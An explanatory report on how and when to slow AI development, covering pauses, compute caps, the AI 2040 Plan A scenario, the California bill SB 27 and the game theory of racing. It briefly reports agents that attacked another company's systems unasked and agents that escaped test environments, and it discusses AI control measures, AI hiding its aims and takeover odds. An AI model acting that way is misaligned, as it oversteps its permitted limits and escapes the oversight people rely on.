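Gan had no evidence for how much governments value survival or control over AI, so these dates are not predictions. The main example also uses milder risks than the rest of the model. With the risks used elsewhere, the agreement would work only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, racing would be so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, so its threat to respond to cheating would not be credible.

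The benefit of a joint pause also depends on whether the first country to reach TED-AI could end the danger everywhere. If it could, a 24-month joint pause would reduce the probability of catastrophe from 80% to 7%. If the other country's AI remained dangerous until it also reached TED-AI, the probability would still be 79% after the same pause.

### Slowing early or late in takeoff

How much time a restriction adds depends on when it starts, and a later start has opposite effects for caps and pauses. The next table shows the results of Gan's equation for a 12-month pause and for a 15% cap that lasts until TED-AI.

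| Start of the restriction | Delay from a 12-month pause | Delay from a 15% cap |
|---|---|---|
| At the AC | 5 months | 7 months |
| 6 months later | 7 months | 6 months |
| 12 months later | 9 months | 4 months |
| 15 months later | 11 months | 2 months |

A late pause keeps more of its delay because the company has little time left in takeoff to use its extra chips. A late cap adds less time because it slows only the remaining research. A government that waits until AI does most of the research would therefore gain little time from a 15% cap, and would need a much stricter cap or a halt to gain more.

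However, a late pause is more dangerous. In Gan's scenario, if development continues at full speed, three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months. In Gan's equations, simply running the current model carries a risk of about 0.2% a month at the start of takeoff and about 5% a month by month 15. A pause in month 15 would therefore begin with a high risk unless companies stopped using their newest models. The government would also have to recognise the right moment to pause while capabilities were changing faster than ever before.

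Time spent early in takeoff is safer than time spent later, and anything researchers learn then can protect every later model. In Gan's strongest version of an early slowdown, the company uses all its compute for safety research for a year, then repeats the original takeoff with one eighth of its compute on capabilities and the rest on safety. Even if safety research were about 30% less productive than Gan assumes, the probability of catastrophe would be 8%. But customers would get no service for 30 months, which few companies or governments would accept.

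If safety research works as well as Gan assumes, a gentler version could meet the same limit on monthly risk with a 7.5-month delay. Customers would lose about 4% of the value they would otherwise have received over five years.

Safety research may become more productive as AI improves, which is the argument for waiting. Researchers could study models more like the dangerous ones and use AI to do more of the work. Methods they develop early might also fail on later designs. Gan's main scenario favours starting early because it assumes that a month of safety research is equally useful throughout takeoff and keeps its full value.

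The best time to start a pause also depends on how long takeoff would otherwise last. *Agreements Have a Clock* considers a leading country that pauses alone for as long as it can without letting its rival overtake it, about 12 months. If takeoff would otherwise take 18 months, the country reduces global risk most by pausing at once. If it would take 36 months, the best time to start is almost 15 months in. Nobody will know how long takeoff will last when it begins, so a government would have to choose when to pause without that information.

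*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that pauses don't give people the most time at the capability levels where they need it. It recommends several layers of restrictions on research compute that can change as AI develops, and a tax on using AI above certain capability levels. A government could start with a loose cap and tighten it as the danger grew. This would leave less overhang than a complete halt, though officials would have to tighten the cap quickly enough.

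The Californian bill combines a cap with a deployment lag, as Lifland and Dean recommend, but its rules cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Lifland and colleagues warn that companies could do their research with smaller models. Algorithms are probably improving so quickly that a new model below that threshold could outperform the older, larger models that a lag of several months would allow. The lag might then do little to slow takeoff, however early the lag took effect.

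The bill's restrictions would start on April 1, 2027. Kokotajlo's median for a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is May 2027, and his co-authors' medians are later that year. If his date is right, the cap would take effect about a month before AI could replace a company's human researchers, and most of the delay an earlier cap could have added would already be lost.

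## What would a slowdown lasting ten years or more look like?

The Californian bill might delay superintelligence by about a year. A ten-year delay would require rules that bind every country with enough chips and stay in force long after AI could have taken over AI research. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario from July 2026, works through such a delay year by year. In it, the United States and China agree to slow down and let each other verify compliance, which delays superintelligence from around 2030 to 2040.

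The AI Futures Project calls this path Plan A and describes it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Five of its six authors gave estimates of its likelihood ranging from 3% to 15% (Hamamoto, 2026, *What Is AI 2040?*). The authors do predict what would follow if governments adopted the plan.

### From the deal to superintelligence

In the scenario, AI is the biggest issue of the 2028 US presidential election. A series of alarming AI systems has convinced American officials that they are losing control, but they fear that slowing down alone would give China the lead. In 2029 the president proposes a joint slowdown and China accepts. Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that China's acceptance might be plausible because it has similar fears about AI and, since it is behind, would benefit from an enforced tie.

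| Years | What happens | What AI companies may do |
|---|---|---|
| 2027–28 | AI agents become a second workforce, and Congress passes a weak transparency law | Develop AI as fast as they can |
| 2029 | The United States and China make a deal, and most other countries join | Run existing models, but train no new ones |
| 2030–35 | Research restarts in public | Train stronger models, up to a ceiling that rises at the same rate in every country |
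| 2035–40 | AI matches top experts in every field (TED-AI) | Use these models, including for safety research, but build nothing more capable |
| 2040 | Governments hand some powers to AI systems they have come to trust | Scale up carefully to superintelligence |

From 2030, companies publish almost everything about how they train their models, though customers' conversations stay private. As a result, dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. Governments also try to get most progress from larger training runs rather than better algorithms, because they can switch off a data centre but can't recall an algorithm once people know it.

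Forethought tentatively prefers to limit hardware first, so that governments don't have to destroy data centres later. Plan A includes preparations for destroying data centres in case governments have to.

### How each country would check the other

The deal doesn't require either country to trust the other. In the first year, companies that have bought computing power equal to more than 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips (worth about $100 million) declare their purchases. Chip factories and other suppliers declare their sales, and analysts compare the lists. Inspectors then visit data centres and fit devices that show whether anyone is training a new model.

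By the end of 2029 in the scenario, each country is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI computing power. Hamamoto reports that the rules eventually cover every owner of more than 0.001% of the world's total, or about 2,800 H100-equivalents. That implies a world total of about 280 million H100-equivalents, so a secret project with 1% would have about 2.8 million. By 2034, the world total is 60 billion. If the secret project couldn't get more chips, its share would have fallen to about 0.005%, though it could still use algorithms that others had published.

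Alexander uses a slightly higher figure for hidden chips, 1.5%. The AI Futures Project calculates that a country would need more than a decade to turn its hidden chips into a decisive advantage. Alexander adds that the monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop. According to 80,000 Hours' interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the equipment would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of a new data centre.

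Legal computing power would keep growing during the slowdown, so if the deal collapsed in 2034, companies would restart the race with more than 200 times as many chips as in 2029, a huge compute overhang. To prevent this, Plan A puts new data centres where the rival country could easily destroy or seize them if the deal collapsed. The United States builds its new data centres in Mongolia, and China builds its own in Canada. The scenario calls this "mutually assured compute destruction". Rivals could also hold remote switches that disable each other's chips.

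If the deal collapses, Kokotajlo wants the world to return roughly to where it was before. But destroying the chips would not erase the algorithms researchers had published since 2030, so a new race would probably still be faster than the old one. The preference for larger training runs over better algorithms is therefore important to the plan.

### What must be true before anyone builds superintelligence

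Plan A pauses at TED-AI because it expects that people could still contain AI at that level, even if the AI had hidden aims. It relies on safeguards that would not contain a superintelligence. The models run in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AI systems from other companies and countries monitor them and report anything suspicious to people.

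During the pause, vast numbers of these AI systems do safety research. People first need enough evidence of their honesty to rely on their work. The AI researchers then look for designs whose behaviour people can understand much better, or even prove things about. Alexander describes two decisions that follow:

- Governments decide whether the AI systems are trustworthy enough to have the final say over a few powers, such as the use of nuclear weapons. People continue to make ordinary policy.
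- The AI systems and governments then decide whether they have a method that will keep a superintelligence safe, which requires stronger evidence.

In the scenario, both answers are yes in about 2040. If the research fails, the pause can continue indefinitely. But after the handover, people could no longer shut the AI systems down, so they couldn't correct a mistake in the first decision. The most dangerous step may therefore come before superintelligence exists.

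Eli Lifland, another author, gives Plan A a 72% chance of avoiding a takeover by AI with the wrong aims, compared with 25% for a race at nearly full speed. He has little confidence in the exact numbers. He estimates that the period between the Automated Coder (AC) and AI capable of a takeover would be about six times as long under Plan A as in the race, and that safety researchers would have about 200,000 times as much computing power. The 72% estimate therefore wouldn't apply to a ten-year delay in which companies did little safety research.

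### How fast is a slow path?

Plan A would not feel slow to most people living through it. Output in the United States grows by about 50% in 2032, compared with about 3% in a usual year. Growth then gets so fast that countries agree to limit it to one doubling a year, using tradable permits for computing power. World output grows roughly 200-fold during the 2030s, an average of about 70% a year. At 3% a year, the same growth would take about 180 years.

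In the scenario, AI and robots do about 20% of all work, by economic value, in 2032 and about 85% in 2035. By 2036–37, only 8% of Americans have paid jobs. Employment figures differ between accounts of the scenario, perhaps because the group has revised it. Hamamoto, who checked the site in October, found employment falling from 52% in 2033 to 17% in 2038.

Americans live mainly on a "citizen's dividend", which the government funds with fees for computing power and robots. In 2025 dollars, it starts at $45,000 per adult in 2032 and reaches about $1 million in 2035. People outside the United States get $1,200 in 2032 and $9,000 in 2035. The authors don't consider this fair and call it "a concession to political reality".

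Kokotajlo expects society to change more slowly than technology, because people will still think at their usual speed. But he expects political parties and ideologies to change beyond recognition. Even if AI never improved beyond its 2026 level, he thinks it would change the world over the next 20 years about as much as the internet did.

### Sabotage or a complete halt instead

The scenario also describes what the United States might do in 2029 without Plan A. The estimates below are Lifland's, except in the last column, which gives the range across five authors.

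| Plan | Approach | Time from AC to AI capable of a takeover | Chance of avoiding a takeover | Chance that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Verified deal with China | About 6 years | 72% | 3–15% |
| B | Sabotage China's AI projects and spend the extra lead on safety | 2–3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+ | Slow American companies through domestic regulation | About 1½ years | 45% | 8–25% |
| D | Race at nearly full speed | About 1 year | 25% | 25–50% |
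| S | Halt progress indefinitely | Not estimated | Not estimated | Not estimated separately |

Plan A's six years are shorter than the scenario's wait until 2040 because AI may be able to take over well before it becomes superintelligent.

Plan B is an option if China won't agree to a deal. The United States would merge its leading AI projects under the president's control and attack China's, first with cyberattacks and then physically. Lifland estimates that this would gain only one to two years compared with a race at nearly full speed. In the scenario, the president has to choose by 2031 between handing control to AI and escalating towards war. The authors think Plan B could gain more time than domestic rules, but that even a well-run version would be much worse than Plan A or a halt. A government might also carry out the sabotage and then not slow down.

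Plan S is a worldwide halt. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, has drafted a treaty for such a halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the computation used to train a model, track chips to enforce the limit, and ban research that leads towards superintelligence. People could keep using current, safe AI. The treaty has no end date, and the halt would last until AI development could continue without the dangers that prompted it.

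Plans A and S begin similarly, with governments locating chips and stopping large training runs. They diverge in 2030, when Plan A restarts research and Plan S bans work on better algorithms. A government could therefore begin before choosing between them, and use the first year to find out how well inspections work.

Under the AI Futures Project's version of Plan S, secret research continues, but at less than a tenth of the earlier pace. Work that would have taken three years would take at least 30. The group is sympathetic to this plan and thinks it might be better than its own, Plan A. It still recommends Plan A because it expects a halt to collapse within about a decade. By then, safety researchers would have learned less because they would have had only the old models to study.

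### Why 2040 and not 2033 or 2060?

When superintelligence arrives depends first on when the slowdown starts. The scenario assumes that without a slowdown, AI would take over AI research in 2030. When Thomas Larsen, its lead author, began the project, he gave this about even odds of happening by that year. The deal comes in 2029. Setting up inspections takes about a year, carefully raising AI to expert level takes five, and the pause for safety research takes another five. If the same deal came in 2027 and each stage took as long, superintelligence would arrive in 2038.

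The group's newer forecasts are a problem for this schedule. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues thought a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would probably arrive in 2027 without a slowdown. On that forecast, AI could be far beyond Plan A's starting level by 2029, unless other restrictions held it back until the deal.

A date such as 2033 would leave only four years for all three stages. Kokotajlo thinks AI systems could hide their aims, so researchers wouldn't always learn from failures in time. They might also have to stop several times and retrain models with a different design. He thinks even a decade probably wouldn't be enough if people did all the research. But a billion trustworthy AI researchers, each thinking 100 times as fast as a person, might plausibly finish in a few years. The 2040 date depends on this help. If people can't tell whether the AI researchers are honest, the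 pause would have to last much longer.

Alexander gives several reasons not to wait until 2060 or later:

- The deal may fall apart. The START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, lasted for decades, but Russia and the United States no longer have one in force. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.
- A secret project with about 1.5% of the chips might catch up after a decade or more.
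- Chips and algorithms keep improving, so a university's computers may eventually be enough to train dangerous AI. Inspectors could not find every such computer.
- A world without superintelligence still faces nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers that AI might help to prevent. As safety research makes AI less dangerous, waiting gains less and these dangers matter more.

These reasons suggest a limit of one or a few decades, but they don't single out 2040. Alexander says the scenario reaches superintelligence soon after the handover partly to keep the story moving. If trusted AI systems said they needed until 2100, he would give them that long, because he expects them to prevent most of the dangers of waiting. Before the handover, every choice of date may be dangerous, as it would be if safety research needed 30 years and the deal could last only 15.

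### Would people lose the benefits of AI?

Supporters of rapid AI development object that a slowdown would delay medical and economic progress. Kokotajlo told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers," and said people must avoid the risks if they want the benefits. Alexander replies that Plan A would bring growth and cures for diseases much sooner than most enthusiasts expect, including a cure for cancer by 2035.

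In the scenario, most of these benefits come from TED-AI, which arrives in 2035 under Plan A and in late 2030 in the race, so the slowdown delays them by closer to five years than ten. Many people could still die because of that delay if AI would otherwise have cured major diseases by 2031. Alexander thinks an uncontrolled race would more likely end in catastrophe than in earlier cures.

His reply also depends on the scenario's economics. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, seriously doubts that any realistic economy could grow by 50% in a year. The authors say they are uncertain about the figures but confident that AI will transform the economy. Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), considers the growth figures too optimistic but thinks the plan would still make sense with much slower growth. The dividend would then be much smaller,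 though, so people who lost their jobs would have less reason to support the deal.

The journalist Timothy Lee finds the entire scenario implausible because he doesn't think superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful. Mowshowitz accepts that people who don't expect superintelligence soon should oppose the plan. Alexander agrees that if AI brings only modest innovations in the 2040s, he is "wrong about everything".

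### Would governments gain too much power?

Séb Krier, who writes about AI policy, argues that governments could use transparency to justify extending their power. The AI Futures Project replied that it wants to spread power among many companies and countries, and doesn't propose nationalising any companies. It also pointed out that the US government already has strong powers over AI companies, and said transparency would let the public see how officials use those powers.

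One reader of the group's announcement doubted that a government would leave AI companies in private hands once it believed superintelligence was near and dangerous. The group's reply to Krier doesn't settle this, because it describes what governments should do rather than what they would be tempted to do. Publishing how companies train their models would at least make it harder for officials to give those models secret loyalties.

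Another concern is that controlling chips would require governments to monitor everyone's computers. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies that ordinary devices are too weak to matter. Plan A estimates that training one leading model would take 5–10% of all the world's phones and computers, which nobody could organise secretly. This is a good reply for the 2030s but may not hold later. Alexander himself warns that as algorithms and chips improve, stopping dangerous training could require measures that look authoritarian. A longer slowdown would make the need for such measures more likely.

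### Could the deal last long enough?

Plan A needs the deal to last about 11 years. Its authors expect a halt under Plan S to collapse within roughly a decade, but they think Plan A would last longer because countries would keep getting better AI and growing richer under it. In Gan's main example, however, a joint pause stopped being worthwhile after about 19 months because growing stocks of chips made cheating easier. Plan A is meant to avoid this by publishing research, inspecting data centres and putting new chips within the rival's reach.

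The software developer Kyle Corbitt criticises that last measure because he can't imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres, especially if the United States chose Canada because China's data centres there would be easy to attack. Mowshowitz doesn't think this is an especially hard part of the plan, provided Canada profits enough.

Kokotajlo compares the deal to the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War. In Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he says the two countries coordinated constantly while still spying on each other, and he imagines hundreds of American and Chinese officials doing the same. He also argues that governments have more reason to restrain their own AI than their nuclear weapons, since AI might turn on the country that built it. The wartime alliance is limited evidence that an 11-year deal would hold, because it lasted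 only about four years and broke down once the common enemy was gone.

### Is ten years long enough?

Nate Soares of MIRI praises the scenario but doubts that Plan A would work as written. He thinks people and AI systems working together on safety would probably reach wrong conclusions and continue when they should stop. He gives the plan some chance of succeeding indirectly, by producing evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to Plan S.

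Plan A allows for this, since governments can extend the pause. But by 2035, they would have a great deal of computing power, the way to build TED-AI would be publicly known, and the economy would depend on TED-AI. A halt at that point would be harder to maintain than one in 2029. Soares and the AI Futures Project mainly disagree about whether help from expert-level AI would be worth this extra danger. Even Kokotajlo thinks Plan A has about a 15% chance of ending in total catastrophe.

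Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who commented on drafts, calls the scenario an optimistic forecast and finds it hard to tell which parts are goals and which are there for realism. He suggested removing the dates so that readers wouldn't fixate on 2040. Mowshowitz replied that critics would then complain about the missing dates, and that they would be right. In *Plan A*, Larsen (2026) defends the format more broadly, arguing that writing out a plan in detail exposes contradictions. He wants supporters of other plans to write theirs out too.

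Many critics think neither the United States nor China would accept such a deal. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* (2026) that he would recommend what he thought was right even if his audience probably wouldn't listen. He has since revised his proposal so that the United States would regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He expects this to slow China too, because much of its progress builds on American research.

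## Have companies and governments agreed to slow down, and would rivals keep to it?

In 2026, the leading American AI companies agreed to more oversight, but only Anthropic adopted a general rule that slows its own research, and that rule is mild. The California bill SB 27 would limit the speed of AI development, but legislators introduced it only in December.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Does it bind anyone? | Does it limit speed? |
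|---|---|---|---|
| July 28 | Open letter from AI company employees | No | No, it is a request for tools that could |
| September 12 | Amodei's first essay | Anthropic, by its own promise | No, the promise covers outside evaluators only |
| September 29 | White House accord | Six companies, without legal force | No, it adds controls and audits |
| November 30 | Amodei's second essay | Anthropic, by its own promise | Yes, through a 14-day wait for each new frontier model |
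| December 3 | Deadlines for the accord | The same six companies, without legal force | No |
| December 7 | SB 27 | Nobody unless it becomes law | Yes, through a research compute cap and a deployment lag |

### From the open letter to the White House accord

The July letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,171 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and that nobody yet has the tools to slow everyone down together, so they asked the US government to help develop those tools. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing them without waiting for the government.

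The letter did not bind the signatories' employers. Google said it was committed to developing AI safely and for the benefit of society, while OpenAI and Anthropic did not comment, according to 凤凰网's *1100名AI巨头员工联名上书，要求美国放慢AI发展速度* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report.

In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been speeding up AI research since about the summer, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had, without being asked, attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He feared that within 6–12 months, a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers by studying them. With today's models to study, he thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

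Amodei proposed three steps:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its commitments.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the first. The second is harder partly because some forms of coordination between companies raise legal problems, so Amodei thinks they need government support.

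Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed the same day that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised access for outside evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, notes that Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centres. Berkowitz reports no response from Google. Neither Altman nor Musk named a speed their companies would not exceed.

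Less than three weeks later, President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor to check it again, and put independent board members in charge of the whole process.

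Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves, though the text leaves room for later laws. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as a finished achievement, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

The accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. By January 31, 2027, they should have minimum internal standards in place and aim to hold a first board review. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are still voluntary and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

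A company could meet all these deadlines while improving its models as fast as it can. The audits might still help with a later slowdown, since auditors who already know a company's systems could check whether it is keeping to a limit on the pace of development sooner than new auditors could.

### Amodei's speed limit

In his second essay, Amodei outlined a law based on five principles. Three (risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators) concern oversight. The other two are a speed limit to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement and a broader principle of pacing the frontier.

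Amodei defines full self-improvement as AI building its successor, which builds the next one, without any human involvement or understanding. Companies have used AI for smaller jobs for years, such as writing code that filters data, so the law has to draw a line somewhere between the two. He suggests a form of deployment lag in which a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

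Anthropic adopted a much shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that waiting 14 days at each new generation of models might delay AI that Anthropic can no longer stop by 84 days, if that AI arrives six generations after full self-improvement begins. He considers this estimate generous because it assumes that all progress stops during each wait.

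A simulation supports his suspicion. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran both waits through the AI Futures Project's takeoff model and found that the 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days and the 60-day wait by 126. The effect is small because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. If the delay kept growing at the same rate, a 90-day wait would delay superintelligence by about six months, and a one-year delay would require a wait of about six months. Amodei's proposed minimum would fall well short of the year or two he hoped for, unless the agency extended it or the law included other limits.

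### California's bill

SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would apply its cap to companies that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and have trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ operations. From July 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services could also limit the rate of AI progress in other ways or require a minimum amount of computing power for safety work.

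The companies would have to report on their models' capabilities and how they divide their computing power. White (2026), in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, says they would report monthly and independent evaluators would verify the reports. But Lifland and colleagues, who advised one of the bill's sponsors, point out that this verification starts only in October 2028, 18 months after the cap. Until then, the regulator would have no power to audit the companies itself. On the AI Futures Project's forecasts, most of takeoff could be over before verification starts.

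Companies would have other ways around the rules. They could choose the method of counting operations that makes their research share look smallest. Startups could use a large company's newest models for AI research without waiting, and the large company might then obtain the results.

Only the state's attorney general could enforce the law. The maximum fine for each day of each violation would be $1 million or a percentage of global annual revenue, whichever is higher. Legislators have not yet chosen the percentage. At $1 million a day, one violation would cost $365 million a year. Anthropic was aiming for a valuation of more than $2 trillion when it prepared to sell shares, according to Basu, and $365 million is less than 0.02% of that. Whether the penalty deters anyone will probably depend on the percentage legislators choose.

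Legislators introduced other bills on the same day. According to Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2026), AB 1 would require embedded evaluators and strengthen the enforcement of California's existing AI law, and SB 11 would impose a moratorium. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. AB 1 would mainly add oversight, while a moratorium would restrict development much more than SB 27's partial limits.

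Mowshowitz endorses SB 27 but writes that a year earlier he would have been too worried about the state applying it badly or too aggressively to do so. He also lists individual employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind as supporters, but their support doesn't commit their employers. The legislature doesn't begin its main work until January 4, 2027, so the April start date would leave about three months to pass the bill and prepare to enforce it.

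A federal law could cover companies nationwide. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*, but Trump could veto a bill, and he has so far preferred self-regulation.

### Has any company actually slowed down?

The clearest case of slowing down is Anthropic's decision to move the first stage of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would wait longer if its safety and security work was not good enough by then. The company used the time to move staff into security and monitoring, and to find and fix over 18,000 security issues, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). It also delayed full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones.

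OpenAI has slowed down too, but mainly in response to specific dangers. In August, it said it would slow development of its Astra model because of cybersecurity concerns. It later paused training after agents escaped their test environments, and cancelled the release of a model over safety concerns. Parrack (2026) estimates in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that failed training runs, pauses and the cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months.

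These delays are small compared with the acceleration METR found. If Anthropic now moves at twice its old pace but made no progress for six weeks, it would still make as much progress in a year as it used to make in about 92 weeks. The loss is probably smaller, because algorithms keep improving during the wait.

Postponing a release may not slow research at all, because the company's researchers can keep using the model internally. Anthropic's delay in internal use is therefore more relevant to takeoff than its pause in releases, though outsiders don't know how much research time the company lost. Audited figures would be stronger evidence of a slowdown if they showed that a company's research compute fell, or grew more slowly than planned, while its total compute kept growing.

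### Should AI companies set their own pace?

Amodei's case for acting alone depends on what he calls a "Race to the Top". When Anthropic adopts a safety practice, some people choose to work there because of it. He asks them to explain their choice to the companies they turned down, and says those companies then take more interest in the practice. He admits this works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

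Competition for staff may lead companies to adopt practices that require little sacrifice, such as publishing a risk assessment, but a long delay shrinks a company's lead. Anthropic, for example, wants the law to require every company to delay for 60 to 90 days but has imposed a delay of only 14 days on itself.

Dave Karpf, who has studied technology executives' writing for years, accepts that commercial competition makes the risks worse. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he objects to leaving the response to the industry, especially to the company that is winning. When Amodei published his first essay, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf thinks regulation should change what companies find profitable.

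The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya went further and accused Amodei of seeking to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. This accusation is harder to apply to SB 27, which would mainly restrict the largest companies, including Anthropic, and would exempt smaller developers. It has more force against rules that would also be expensive for small companies, or against a voluntary arrangement whose terms the leading companies choose.

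Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects instead that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job carefully. If Amodei is wrong, a modest slowdown could leave companies better organised but still unable to control superintelligence.

OpenAI and Anthropic both support pacing, but their actions suggest they would set the limit at different points. Anthropic's waiting period applies to every new frontier model, even one that has shown no sign of danger. OpenAI has mostly slowed particular models after finding a problem. OpenAI's approach delays safe models less, but it depends on tests that reveal the danger before the model does important research. People also disagree about how to slow development. Roon, a pseudonymous commentator known for working at OpenAI, thinks AB 1 seems good but worries about SB 27's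 cap on the share of computing power used for research.

### Why rivals may race even if both prefer to slow down

Suppose two equally advanced companies each choose whether to slow down or race. In the table below, the first number is the value of the outcome to company A, and the second is its value to company B. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
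| A slows down | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose whether to race or slow down, and a higher score means a better outcome for that company. If B slows down, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing down. A does better by racing in both cases, and so does B, so both race and get 1 each, though they would get 3 each if both slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A joint promise to slow down doesn't solve it, because each company still gains by breaking the promise.

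Verification can change the choice. Suppose that if B catches A cheating in time, B resumes racing and both get 1. If the chance of catching A is p, cheating gives A an average of

4 × (1 − p) + 1 × p = 4 − 3p.

Honest cooperation gives A a payoff of 3, so A should keep the agreement if p is above one third. Detection counts towards p only if it happens before A has gained an unbeatable lead, because later detection doesn't deter cheating.

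A penalty can work too. If racing always brought a fine worth 2 points, A would get 2 by racing while B slowed down and −1 by racing while B raced, so slowing down would be better in both cases. Within one country, a court can impose such a fine, which is one reason to want a law even when every company already says it supports pacing.

A large lead can also give A a reason to slow down. If A is two years ahead, it can slow down for a year and still finish first, so slowing down while B races may be worth 3 to it instead of 0. Racing might be worth only 2, because it adds danger and A would finish first anyway. However, B still has no reason to slow down, and A's incentive to race returns as the gap closes.

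The table also assumes that the winner of a race benefits from winning. If racing is likely to end with AI out of everyone's control, racing while the other company slows down may be worth 2 instead of 4. Each company would then slow down if it trusted the other to do so, but would still race if it expected the other to race. The main obstacle would be distrust, and inspections could remove much of it.

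Häggström thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take every chance to delay it, so a company should not wait for its rivals. This view has become known as SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". Scott Alexander has argued against it, while Mowshowitz and the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin have criticised Alexander's arguments. In the table's terms, Häggström ranks slowing down above racing whatever the rival does. But one company stopping would not by itself stop the others, so its effect on when superintelligence arrives depends largely on whether it persuades rivals or governments to act.

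A voluntary agreement becomes more fragile as more companies join. If six companies each had an independent 90% chance of keeping a promise, the chance that all six would keep it would be 53%. Their decisions wouldn't be independent, though, because one company breaking the promise would give the others a reason to break it too.

### Can the United States afford to slow down?

Between countries, the argument often depends on the size of the American lead. Avi Parrack, writing for Forethought, thinks the United States leads China by only a few months in research but by several years in computing power, with about nine times as much AI compute. Parrack concludes that the United States has enough of a lead to run research below full speed while companies continue to deploy AI.

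A leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that this makes the American company's research about 1.9 times as fast at the same level of capability. It could therefore give up much of its research compute before it became slower than its rival.

For example, suppose both companies use 66% of their compute for capability research, and the American one then cuts its share to 19%. Because it has 3.5 times as many chips, it would still have about as much research compute as the Chinese company and would do research at about the same pace. A stricter cap would start to shrink its lead. With a 15% cap, it would have about 80% as much research compute as the Chinese company and would do research at about 89% of the speed.

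Parrack adds that the compute the United States doesn't use for research would still be valuable. Suppose China has one unit of compute and uses half of it for research. If the United States matches that half-unit from its nine, it has 8.5 units left to deploy, or 17 times what China has left. It could use them to run AI workers in the economy or to defend against attacks. This advantage would matter most if American and Chinese AI were about equally capable. If China reached superintelligence first, a larger number of weaker American systems might not make up the difference.

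Parrack also argues that pacing may not slow a company much overall, because a steadier company might avoid the accidents and failed training runs that have held up OpenAI. This could offset a mild slowdown, but it is unlikely to offset one meant to add a year, since the setbacks Parrack cites caused delays of only weeks to months.

Parrack considers three ways the argument could fail. The first is that China might pool its compute while the United States doesn't. Suppose four American companies split nine units of compute equally and each uses 19% for research. Each would have about 0.43 units for research, while a single Chinese project that used 66% of China's one unit would have 0.66. Each American company would do research at about 80% of the Chinese project's speed. If the companies could share their research, they would have 1.7 units together and stay well ahead, but rivals would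 probably need the government's help to cooperate that closely.

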